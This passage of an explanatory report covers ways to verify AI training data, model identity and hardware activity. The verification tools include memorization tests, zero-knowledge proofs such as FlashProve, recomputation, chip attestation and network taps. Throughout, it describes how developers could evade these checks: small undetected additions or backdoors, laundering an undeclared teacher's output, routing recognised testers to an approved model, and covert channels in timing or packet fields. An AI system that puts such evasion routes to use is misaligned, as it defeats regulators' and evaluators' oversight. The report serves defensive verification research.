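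Choi and colleagues make swapped data detectable by having the order of the data depend on its content. The training program hashes every document, joins the hashes to a number that the developer picks, and hashes the result to get the random seed for the run. If a developer trains on a set that contains forbidden documents and later declares a cleaned version, removing even one document changes the seed and therefore the entire order. When the order is divided into 18 equal segments, about 17 out of 18 documents in the cleaned version would land in a segment where the developer had not trained on them.

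The verifier can detect a false order by counting how many of the documents that should belong to a segment rose in memorization by more than the median document in the whole dataset. In a false order, about half of them will. If 70 out of 100 do, the probability that a false order would produce at least 70 is about 1 in 25,000.

A developer could also replace part of the run. In one simulated attack, Choi and colleagues joined the first nine checkpoints of one GPT-2 run to the later checkpoints of a second run, which could have started with undisclosed data. The weights jumped at the join, and the checkpoints after it no longer showed memorization of the earlier segments. In another attack, they filled the gap between two real checkpoints with weighted averages of the two. The loss on unused documents looked normal, but the averaged checkpoints failed the memorization test because no training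 had produced them.

To test whether missing data could be detected, they skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment and estimated the skipped share from 1% of the documents, over 20 random seeds. The estimate consistently separated honest segments from segments with even 5% missing. It is only an upper bound, so the verifier has to retrain a flagged segment to confirm the omission. For the smallest Pythia model, the bound was too loose to be useful. For the 1-billion-parameter model, with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, it was about 5% even when nothing was missing, so a smaller omission would not stand out.

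Extra data are harder to find, because the verifier can only score documents it knows about. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single GPT-2 segment, either 50% more web text or 5% more data consisting of code from GitHub. The memorization test showed no difference, but the weights moved unusually far during the segment, and retraining it on the declared data gave visibly different weights. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, retraining also exposed an addition of about 3% to one segment.

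A verifier therefore needs a way to choose which segments to retrain. If the developer spreads extra data over the whole run, there is no spike, but almost any segment will fail when retrained. If it puts the data in one segment and keeps the amount small enough to avoid a spike, a verifier that retrains two of the 18 segments at random has an 11% chance of picking that segment. The developer could also hide the spike by skipping as much declared data as it adds, though the test for missing data may then flag the segment.

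Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), because small additions can pass. A GPT-2 segment in the experiment contains about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens, or the text of roughly 250 novels. Teaching a model the contents of a single forbidden manual takes far less text.

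Proofs that cover every update, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, do not miss small additions to the training data. An extra document would need an extra update, which the chain of proofs does not allow. The sampled step proofs proposed for larger runs can miss a small addition, just as random retraining can.

### Labels, manifests and signatures

Suppose the developer has shown that it used the committed articles and no others. The verifier still has only the developer's word that they are licensed medical articles. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* goes further than most training proofs in this direction, because it puts the labels inside the commitment. Each leaf of its Merkle tree is

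leaf = H(input ‖ expected answer ‖ metadata)

The metadata give the source, the licence, a hash of the preprocessing code and tags such as "medical" or "safety". Before training, the developer publishes the hash of a separate manifest that lists the licences and code versions the rules allow.

The protocol then draws the batches in one of two ways. With public sampling, anyone can recompute from a shared seed which examples each step uses. With private sampling, the developer proves that the examples come from the committed tree without revealing which ones they are. The developer can also prove that it kept to quotas. If the manifest allows 5,000 medical examples per pass through the data, the proof adds up the medical tags of the examples drawn and shows that the total is at most 5,000. An auditor can ask for such totals without learning which examples they include.

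The experiments use up to 200,000 instruction–response pairs, with 5% set aside for validation. At a batch size of 64, one pass takes about 3,000 steps. At the reported 17 to 31 seconds per step, proving them one after another would take 14 to 26 hours. The paper reports a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check, and no quota violations. All of these checks rely on the tags, so a novel tagged as a medical article counts as a medical article. The hash makes it impossible to change a tag later, but it doesn't show whether the tag was correct.

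Someone other than the developer can digitally sign a file. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly those bytes. Some cameras now sign photographs this way under a standard called C2PA, as Balan and colleagues describe. The signature shows that a particular camera recorded the pixels, but it would be just as valid if the photographer had pointed the camera at a screen displaying a fake image.

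Signatures also tend to become invalid before training begins, because developers crop images, strip the formatting from web pages, remove duplicates and turn text into tokens, and each change gives the file a new hash. Editing software can sign the new version, but the verifier then has to trust that software. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that an edited image came from a signed original through permitted edits. An early system, PhotoProof, took about five minutes for an image of 128 × 128 pixels, and later ones handle high-definition images. Balan and colleagues conclude that the processing of training data as a whole is not yet fully verifiable.

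### Datasets signed by an outside authority

In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital vouches for the data. The hospital builds a Merkle tree over each of its datasets and signs the root together with a description of the records, such as "women over 65 with cancer". A company then fine-tunes a model on one of these datasets. When a user asks a question, the company returns the answer with a proof that the training data carry the hospital's signature. The user learns neither the records nor the weights.

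The design avoids the computation needed to prove the training steps. The company subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the change ΔW. It then derives a list of random-looking numbers v from the secret random strings in its commitments to the signed description and the signature. It multiplies ΔW and v entry by entry and adds up the products. If ΔW is (3, −1) and v is (2, 5), the result is 3 × 2 + (−1) × 5 = 1. The company proves that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, that it computed this sum correctly for every layer, and that the proof belongs to this question and answer.

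None of these steps depends on how the company obtained ΔW. If it had trained on other data and got (0, 4), the sum would be 20, and it could prove that just as well. The paper claims that a valid proof ties the model to the signed dataset, but its formal definition of a forgery covers only proofs that contain a signature the authority never issued. The definition doesn't cover a company that holds a genuinely signed dataset but trains on something else. The system therefore shows that the company has an authenticated dataset, but a separate proof of training is needed to show that the company used it. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining the system with proofs of training and of the model's answers.

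They tested the system on a laptop, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. They report that producing a proof takes 0.8 seconds for eight layers and 1.5 seconds for 32. These figures are hard to rely on, because the paper's comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds for this system, and the timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers are identical to those for one, two and three datasets.

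The threat model assumes that the authority is honest. This may be reasonable for a hospital with no stake in the model. In an agreement between states, however, the authority could be a ministry of the state under inspection, and its signature would then add little to the developer's own statement.

### Signed claims about the pipeline

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) applies methods that software companies already use to track where their code comes from. The training pipeline issues a signed record with hashes of the datasets, training code, software environment, settings and logs. The record also contains the hash of the resulting model, so nobody can attach the record to a different model. Before an organisation uses a model, a checking program (a "promotion gate") verifies the record and allows, quarantines or blocks the model.

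Such a record takes little computing power, because the pipeline only hashes and signs, but nothing guarantees that it is true. A developer that controls both the pipeline and the key can sign a statement that the model came from dataset X after training it on dataset Y. A verifier can catch the lie only by other means, such as repeating a segment of the training, though the record then shows who made the false claim. Tan and colleagues do not assume that signed records are reliable or always available. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when opened, and the gate quarantines it. Their four-page paper describes how they would measure delays and false alarms but contains no measurements.

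### Running a content classifier inside a proof

For some labels, the verifier can rely on a program instead of a signer. The two sides agree on a classifier, such as one that flags text about making pathogens, and the developer proves the result of running it on every document in the committed dataset. The verifier sees the number of flagged documents but not the documents. Balan and colleagues describe a system of this type, ZKAudit, in which a developer computes a function of its committed data or model and proves the result. The reported costs run from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for a counterfactual audit, which asks how the model would have turned out under different training. For a given classifier, the cost rises with the amount of text, so these figures are little help in estimating the cost for a dataset of trillions of tokens.

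The proof shows what the classifier returned, but the classifier can be wrong. For example, a classifier that flags 95% of hazardous documents and 0.1% of harmless ones will mistakenly flag about 10,000 documents in a dataset of 10 million harmless ones. If the rule allows 12,000 flags to leave honest developers some room, a dishonest developer can add about 2,100 hazardous documents without breaking the rule. If the rule instead required developers to remove every flagged document, about 5% of the hazardous ones would still get through.

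A developer that has the classifier can do better than chance by testing each document in advance and rewording the ones the classifier flags. The auditor can make this harder by revealing the classifier only after the developer has committed to the dataset. The auditor can do this only once per dataset, because the developer knows the classifier from then on. Whoever writes or trains the classifier decides what counts as hazardous, so both sides have to trust that choice.

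### A dataset that passes every check and is still mislabelled

To see how these checks work together, suppose an archive has licensed 960,000 of the million medical articles to the developer. A contractor who assembles the dataset adds the other 40,000, copied from a subscription journal, and tags them with the archive's name and licence. The archive signs the root of the finished dataset without checking the articles against its catalogue. The developer trains on the whole dataset and supplies every kind of evidence described above.

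| Check | What the verifier learns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle path | The article and its tag are in the committed dataset | Pass |
| Manifest | Every licence tag is on the allowed list | Pass |
| Quota | The number of articles with each tag is within its limit | Pass |
| Proof of every update | The developer trained on committed articles only | Pass |
| Authority's signature | The archive signed this root | Pass |
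| Signed pipeline record | The dataset hash matches the one in the record | Pass |
| Hazard classifier | The program flags none of the articles | Pass |

Every result in the table is correct, but 4% of the licence tags are false. To find the false tags, somebody has to compare the articles with a source the contractor did not control. An auditor who opens 100 random articles and looks them up in the archive's catalogue has a 98% chance of finding at least one that does not belong. If the contractor had added only 1,000 articles, the chance would be about 10%. An employee who knows how the contractor worked might report the false tags sooner.

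The archive could also have published a Merkle root over its own catalogue before the contractor started. The developer would then have to show a path in the archive's tree for every article, and it would have none for the 40,000 additions. This works only if the articles in the dataset match the archive's copies byte for byte, or if the developer can prove how it processed them. It would detect articles the contractor added, but not articles the archive itself had no right to license, because the archive's tree would contain those too.

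### Data that do not exist before training

All of these methods assume that the developer can commit to the dataset before training. In reinforcement learning, the developer can't do this because the model produces the data during the run. The data are records of its scored attempts at tasks, called episodes.

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because the data are unknown in advance. An attacker who knows the current weights can construct a batch that pushes them in a chosen direction. The protocol defends against such made-up data by fixing the dataset and deriving the seed from it, so the developer has to choose the documents before it knows the weights they will update. In reinforcement learning, the developer knows the current weights when it produces each batch. Choi and colleagues do extend the method to ordinary datasets that arrive one after another,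 by deriving a new seed from each. That fixes the order within a batch, but it doesn't show where the batch came from.

A developer could instead commit in advance to the tasks, the environment's code, the scoring program and the seed for the model's random choices. These and the current weights would determine each batch, so a verifier could regenerate a sample. The commitment would also have to include the rule for discarding episodes. Otherwise the developer could generate a hundred times as many episodes as it needs and keep only those that teach the model what the developer wants.

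Regeneration fails when an episode depends on something outside the committed files, such as a live website or a human rater's judgement. The developer can hash these inputs as they arrive so that it can't rewrite them later, but the verifier has to trust whoever recorded them. If a neural network scores the episode, its training data also influence the result and need their own commitment.

### Synthetic data and undeclared teachers

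Developers also train models on text written by other models. They can commit to this text in advance, but the commitment doesn't show which model wrote it. In the 20,000-chip cluster, the developer could have the undeclared model B write two million documents, add them to model A's dataset, and tag them as the output of a public model. The Merkle paths would be valid, the proofs would show that A trained on these documents, and the memorization test results would be consistent with this. A's FLOP count would leave out the computation that went into B, even though A would have gained some of B's abilities.

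A rule could require the developer to record, for each synthetic document, the model that wrote it (the teacher), the prompt and the random seed. The verifier would then rerun the declared teacher on a sample and compare its outputs with the documents. As with altered training steps, if another model wrote 1% of the documents, checking 300 would detect this about 95% of the time. The check requires the teacher to run deterministically and the verifier to have access to its weights.

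This check has two gaps. The developer can put a document written by B into the prompt and ask the declared teacher to repeat it, which it will do perfectly. An auditor who reads the prompts would notice an exact copy, but would find it harder to object to a request to rewrite a passage more clearly. The developer can also have the declared teacher write 100 versions of each document and let B choose the best. Every document in the dataset then came from the declared teacher, so regenerating the documents does not reveal that B selected them.

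Even with a complete record for the teacher, the same question applies to the teacher's own training data. Following the chain to its start would require a commitment and a proof for every earlier model. Even an honest developer may be unable to provide these, because text collected from the web already includes the output of models whose makers never declared anything.

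## Linking the model in service to the committed model

A developer can prove how it trained model A, let outside testers examine it, win approval for it, and then answer customers with model B. Replies from either model would look competent. Many customers also reach models through a gateway, a company that forwards requests to several developers' models and can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds the case of an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user, and says that a reply's quality is not a reliable sign of its source.

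The missing assurance is what Allen and colleagues call computational integrity, a certificate that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. Here the program is the committed model, the input is the prompt and the output is the reply. A provider can supply a zero-knowledge proof with the reply. A verifier who holds the committed weights can instead recompute a sample of replies, and one who has only customer access can statistically compare the service with a reference copy of the model.

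### A proof for each reply

A language model writes one token at a time. It reads everything so far and scores every possible next token. In the simplest mode, called greedy decoding, the program always picks the token with the highest score. For a prompt x and a reply with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the provider shows that it knows weights M and a random string s such that:

- C_M = Com(M; s), so M opens the published model commitment;
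- at each checked position t, yₜ is the highest-scoring token when M reads x followed by y₁ … yₜ₋₁.

The verifier has C_M, the prompt and the reply, but never sees M. The provider can make the proof after sending the reply, because it can then compute the scores for all positions of the finished text in one pass.

FlashProve is an open-source prototype that proves statements of this kind. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released it in November 2026 with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes an offline phase, in which the provider commits to one exact set of weights, and an online phase, in which a GPU produces a proof for each request.

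The proofs rely on hash functions. In such systems, the prover writes out a long, redundantly encoded record of the computation and commits to it with a Merkle root. A hash of that root then determines which positions the prover must open, so the prover cannot choose them and the verifier does not have to request them. Because the encoding spreads any error over much of the record, a limited number of openings is enough.

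The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion to process each token. The prover's work grows with the number of parameters used per token, and the prover loads the weights from ordinary memory piece by piece, so one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU is enough. The figures below are Anthropic's own measurements.

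| Step | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests or so |
| Proving, 24 requests at a time | 111 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Proving, one request at a time | 17 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

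Proving a batch of 24 requests takes about 220 seconds, so a user would have the reply long before the proof. Checking a proof needs no GPU, but a regulator that checked a million a day would download almost 19 terabytes and keep about 240 processor threads busy around the clock.

The last row compares against vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, says the comparison covers prompt processing. Reading a prompt takes less GPU time per token than writing a reply, so the overhead for a whole conversation is probably lower than 72 times. That is still far too high for a large service to prove every reply. Proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7% to a provider's prompt-processing time, but somebody else would have to choose which request.

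Earlier systems were much less efficient. Qu, Sun and colleagues wrote in *zkGPT* that the systems before theirs either could not handle language models or were very inefficient. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor core, but does not describe the experimental setup. At that speed, a 1,024-token request would take about 43 hours.

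VerInf, an earlier system and the closest comparison, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick, according to the Anthropic figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about a minute for the same amount of text in a single request, and about nine seconds of GPU time per 1,000 tokens in a batch. Attestable, a start-up, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. noze describes those figures as alpha results, with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

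### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply together, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae also reports that the time the prover takes could leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic did not address in this version.

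A more basic restriction, as with the earlier proofs of training, is that the proof covers an integer version of the model, not the floating-point version that providers normally run. The two versions often agree on the next token, but a long reply gives them many chances to differ. The team compared 192 replies from floating-point inference with the integer model's choices, and none matched at every position. Even if the two versions agreed at 98% of positions, a 300-token reply would match completely only about once in 430 attempts.

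A provider that wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the integer version. Safety testers would also have to test that version, because results for the floating-point model would describe a slightly different model. FlashProve also has a more flexible policy that accepts some tokens other than the top choice. Ticong points out that a pass under this policy depends on the configured limits and doesn't establish how the text was generated. A cheaper model that imitates the committed one could pass if the limits are loose.

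The proof covers only the positions selected for checking. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one generated token per request, but FlashProve also tested checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed. If the proof covers only the last token of a 300-token reply, another model could have written the first 299, because the proof takes those tokens as given and shows only what the committed model would write next.

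The verifier also needs the complete input. Many services put hidden instructions before the user's prompt, and the model's reply depends on them. A user who doesn't know these instructions can check the proof only if the provider commits to them and the proof system can keep part of the prompt hidden.

Users have to get the commitment from someone other than the service they are checking. Otherwise a gateway could commit to a cheap model, label it as an expensive one, and supply valid proofs for every reply. A safety tester could publish the commitment with its report. To confirm that the commitment matches the model it tested, the tester could ask for proofs of the replies it received in testing.

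The software is another possible source of error. The team stated and proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The repository contains a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A mistake in the verifier could let a false proof through. A mistake in the prover cannot do that, but it could leak information about the weights. Anthropic labels the code an unmaintained research artifact and has not announced plans to use it for its commercial Claude models.

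### Recomputing a sample of replies

A verifier that is allowed to hold the weights doesn't need proofs. It hashes its copy to confirm that it matches the commitment, picks some of the service's logged prompts and replies at random, and runs them through the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as another approach researchers have taken to the same goal. Checking a reply takes roughly as much computation as processing a prompt of the same length. In the GPU time FlashProve needs for one proof, a verifier could recompute about 70 replies.

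Generating the reply again and comparing the two texts would not work, because services usually pick tokens at random. If the model gives "river" a probability of 60%, "lake" 30% and "pond" 10%, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. It outputs "river" if the number is below 0.6, "lake" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "pond" otherwise. A second run draws a new number and may output a different word, which can change all the text that follows.

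A model's answers can still vary with the randomness turned off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that this happens even when the program always takes the most probable token, both on commercial services and on users' own machines with standard software such as vLLM. The cause is rounding, as in training, and here the result can also vary with the number of requests a GPU handles at once. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software produce different outputs on different GPUs. A verifier whose hardware differs from the provider's will therefore see mismatches even if the provider is honest.

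The verifier can avoid the divergence by scoring the text the provider sent. At each position, it gives the committed model the prompt and the reply so far, and checks the probability the model assigns to the next token of the reply. One unlikely token then affects only its own score, because the model predicts each later token from the text the user received.

The verifier needs enough text for the scores to reveal a substitution. Suppose the committed model's top choice of token appears at 60% of positions in its own replies and at 55% in a substitute's. The verifier rejects the provider if the share of matching positions is below 57.5%. If the positions were independent, the error rates would be as follows.

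| Tokens scored | Honest provider rejected | Substitute accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 31% | about 31% |
| 1,000 | about 5% | about 6% |
| 10,000 | about 2 in 10 million | about 3 in 10 million |

The percentages are invented, but the way the errors shrink with more text is general. Halving the gap between the models' match rates quadruples the amount of text required. If the substitute were a compressed copy of the committed model that matched at 59% of positions, the verifier would need about 25,000 tokens to reach the error rates in the second row. A provider that used the 55% model for only a tenth of its replies would shift the overall share of matches by half a percentage point, and the verifier would need about 100,000 tokens. Scoring each long reply separately can help in this case, because a substituted reply then stands out from the honest ones.

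### Removing the sampling noise with a shared seed

A verifier that knows the random numbers can do much better. If the provider derives them from a recorded seed, the verifier can regenerate them and work out which token the committed model should have written. Suppose rounding on the verifier's GPU moves the boundary between "river" and "lake" from 0.600 to 0.601. The two machines disagree only if the random number falls between those values, which happens about once in 1,000 draws. A substitute model with the boundary at 0.5 would disagree with the verifier about once in ten draws.

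At these rates, a 300-token reply would contain 0.3 mismatches on average if the provider was honest and 30 if it used the substitute. A verifier that rejects replies with ten or more mismatches would almost never accuse an honest provider and would miss the substitute less than once in 10,000 replies. Without the seed, the test would need many thousands of tokens to be as reliable.

The provider must not be able to choose the seed after it has the text it wants to send, because it could then search for a seed that makes the text fit the committed model better. A rule can derive the seed from the prompt and a number that the verifier supplies, much as the training protocols fix the order of the data before the run starts.

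A test that tolerates mismatches can also miss small edits. A provider, or an attacker on its servers, could change up to nine tokens of a 300-token reply and still pass the test in the example. Removing one "not" from a medical answer can reverse its meaning. An exact proof over every position would catch this edit, but it would also reject replies that differ only because of rounding.

Recomputation requires the developer to trust the verifier with its weights, or to let the verifier work on a secured machine inside the developer's data centre. The verifier also reads the sampled conversations, so the service's users must accept this or the machine must keep the text from leaving. A provider that refuses to share the weights can commit to the intermediate results of each reply in a Merkle tree and open a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes much less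 computation than a full proof, but each check catches a substitution only with some probability, so the method suits audits with many queries.

### Testing a service from the outside

A customer who has neither proofs nor weights can still test a service by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy of the model running on a trusted machine. The customer sends both the same prompts many times and checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

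For example, a tester asks both the reference and the service for a random number from 1 to 10, 100 times each. The reference answers 7 in 60 attempts and the service in 40. To judge the difference, the tester shuffles all 200 answers together, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and records the difference in the number of 7s. Over thousands of shuffles, a difference of 20 or more in either direction arises by chance in about 1 of every 140, so the tester has good reason to think that the two differ. Someone who tests 140 honest services this way should expect to accuse about one of them wrongly, and would need to repeat the test before publicly naming a service.

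Such tests can detect a swap between clearly different models, a heavily compressed copy, or a service that cuts off long prompts. They can't identify the cause of a difference, because a hidden instruction about tone, a changed sampling setting or a new content filter can shift the answers as much as another model would. A tester has to rule these out before accusing a provider of substitution, and usually needs the provider's help to do so.

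The tests also miss a substitute that behaves differently only in rare cases. A developer could fine-tune the approved model to answer questions about one dangerous subject while leaving the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged. A tester who never asks about that subject will find no difference. Recomputing a random sample of real conversations has the same weakness if the subject rarely comes up, but the sample at least reflects what users ask.

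A provider can also recognise the test. Sending one prompt a hundred times is unusual, and a provider can direct suspicious accounts to the approved model while everybody else gets a cheaper one. Testers can use many accounts and prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, but they then need more of them. Zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation are less exposed to this evasion, because the verifier can pick from replies that the provider has already sent.

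The other difficulty is obtaining a reference copy. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama 4 Maverick and check its hash. For a closed model, outsiders have at best the service's earlier answers, perhaps from when safety testers were examining it. Comparing new answers with those can show that the service has changed since then, but it doesn't link either set of answers to the committed weights.

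### Replies that nobody checks

FlashProve and recomputation check the text of a reply, not which model wrote it. A reply from an undeclared model would pass if it exactly matched what the committed model would have written. This does little harm to the user, who still gets the same answer. A larger problem is that a provider can choose which replies to submit for checking. For example, it could attach proofs to replies from its main service while running another product on a different model.

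Customers can close part of this gap, because they have copies of the replies they received. A rule could require the provider to prove any reply on demand, and treat a refusal as a violation. The provider would have to sign its replies when it sends them. Otherwise a customer could invent a reply and complain that no proof for it exists.

Customers have no copies of what a developer does with its models in-house. In the 20,000-chip cluster, the developer could answer every customer with model A and supply a valid proof for every reply, while using the undeclared model B to write its software or plan its research. According to Razzaq, Anthropic suggests that regulators could use the proofs to make developers serve only approved models. The proofs can support this for replies to customers who ask for a proof. For work that stays inside the company, a regulator would have to account for what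 all the chips in the cluster were doing, for instance by recomputing samples of everything the developer has logged.

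## Recording what the hardware did: chip attestation, network taps and sensors

A regulator that recomputes samples from a developer's logs can check only the work the developer logged. In the 20,000-chip cluster, the developer could keep complete logs for model A and none for model B. It could also commit to a run that never took place, for instance to explain why B's chips were busy. To catch either lie, the regulator needs a record that the developer cannot write alone. The chip can sign a statement about the software it started, a device on the network cables can hash the traffic, and a meter can record the machines' power use.

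### A signed statement from the chip

Attestation is a statement, signed with a key held in hardware, about which software a chip has started. Cloud companies already sell it as part of "confidential computing". Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
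2. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. With secure boot, the machine also refuses to start any layer that lacks an approved signature.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce and the hashes.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, checks the nonce, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

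A common way to combine the hashes is mₖ = H(mₖ₋₁ ‖ H(layer k)), where mₖ₋₁ is the running value before layer k starts. Changing one character of the operating system changes the running value for that layer and every later one. The nonce prevents a developer from reusing an old report.

A hash is useful only if the verifier knows which program produces it. The software therefore has to be public and build identically every time, so that anyone can compile the source and compare the hashes. A substitution is exposed if even one honest person publishes a mismatch.

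The report covers software, and its hashes need not include any data or weights. A developer could add the weights by having the attested program compute the commitment C_M from the weights it loads and include the result in the signed report. The verifier would then know that a genuine chip had loaded the committed weights after the verifier chose the nonce. A training program could also sign the commitments to the dataset it read and the model it produced. This would give the developer something close to a proof of training with little overhead, since Trask and colleagues cite a figure below 5% for running on protected GPUs. *Attestable Audits* (2025) likewise describes the guarantees as similar to those of zero-knowledge proofs.

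A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics, while an attestation relies on the chip maker. The maker has to keep the secrets safe and issue certificates only for genuine chips. It also supplies the lowest layer of firmware, which is closed-source, so nobody else can rebuild it. A verifier can insist on a recent version, and because the maker ships the same firmware to every customer, an operator can't use a special version against one victim. Trask and colleagues conclude that the machine's operator and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat. That may satisfy a company renting servers, but a Chinese inspector would have to believe that an American chip maker would never certify a fake chip at its government's request.

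If the attested program accepts remote logins, an administrator can change the code after the chip has signed the report. The software for such machines therefore leaves out remote login.

Attackers can also target the hardware. *Attestable Audits* mentions side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, and memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory location. If a flaw is in a particular software version, verifiers can reject reports that contain that version's hash. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on commercial secure hardware. These matter more for AI verification than for ordinary cloud computing, because the party under inspection has the chips in its own building. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign reports about software that never ran.

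### Two pilots with secret models and secret tests

The best-documented use of attestation in AI oversight has a slightly different purpose, which is to keep test questions and model weights secret during an evaluation. The developer could train on the questions if it saw them, and it doesn't want to hand over its weights. The evaluator and the developer can each send their data to an enclave, a part of a machine whose memory the chip encrypts with a temporary key so that the machine's operator can't read it. Before sending anything, each side checks the attestation report to see what the enclave's software will do with its data.

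In 2024, staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset, both as stand-ins. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against mock versions of the two, both organisations reviewed and approved it, and the enclave ran it and shut down. NVIDIA and Microsoft ran the services that checked the attestation reports. The whole process took 28 minutes. The transfer, computation and return of results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on the code.

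The pilot showed that two organisations could go through the procedure together. OpenMined later wrote, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the pilot had not reached its main goal of protecting real secrets on both sides. The researcher could also see the model's architecture.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test with real secrets in August 2026. Google DeepMind loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with one H100 on Google's cloud. The prompts, which no model had processed before, came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with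 its own prompts.

Trask and colleagues list the weaknesses of this setup in *Double Blind Evals*. The software that ran Gemini contained proprietary parts, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that it made only harmless calls, a limitation AVERI knowingly accepted. Outsiders also can't reproduce the operating system's builds exactly, because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Because Google also owned the model and operated the cloud, the argument that an operator would need to collude with the chip maker is less reassuring to the evaluator than usual.

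The published procedure also has no step that compares the weights in the enclave with a commitment, so the evaluator has to trust Google that the model it tested is the one customers use. Having the enclave hash the weights would fix this. Larger models are harder to handle because they need many chips, and the report on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between protected GPUs could leak information about a model.

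### Taps that send out only hashes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, has published a design for agreements between rival states that doesn't require trusting the chip maker. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that the prover and verifier are governments working with all their domestic companies, with the best hacking capabilities in the world. He doubts that either would trust any single chip. Researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Nuclear arms controllers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

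The design therefore leaves the AI chips alone and records what goes in and out of the building or of a group of servers. Suppose a customer sends a request to a model inside:

1. The request enters over a fibre link, and the reply leaves over the same link. A tap on the link copies everything that crosses it, including file transfers and administrators' commands.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of network packets. It has fixed circuits for this job and runs no software that an attacker could change.
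3. The tap sends out the hashes and nothing else. It leaves out even the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Prover and verifier each note when a hash arrives.
4. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives both sides the same signal. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent exactly those hashes.
5. The prover keeps the traffic, or the means to regenerate it, and writes a manifest that says what each stretch of hashes contains.

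The verifier supplies the tap and relies on it. The prover does not need to trust the tap, because it can predict every bit the tap should send. If the tap replaced a hash with a piece of the model's weights, the output would not match the prover's own calculation. The only parts both sides must trust are optical ones such as the splitter, in which glass fibres touch and share the light. Such parts contain no logic that could serve the other side, and inspectors can check them under a microscope.

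A malicious tap could still send the correct hashes and hide a message in their timing or in the colour of the light. The prover therefore passes the signal through its own equipment, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back and sends it on at a different time. Because the verifier can't trust that equipment, another splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with what it sent.

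The prover could also hide messages in outgoing traffic. Network packets have fields that can hold almost any number, such as the starting number for counting the bytes in a connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a related design in which a device overwrites these fields with random numbers. If either side chose these numbers, it could use them to send messages, so each side commits to a number, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them. With single digits, the prover's 7 and the verifier's 5 might add up to 12, and the last digit, 2, would be the result. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to commit before it learns the other's number.

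### Opening a sample in an isolated room

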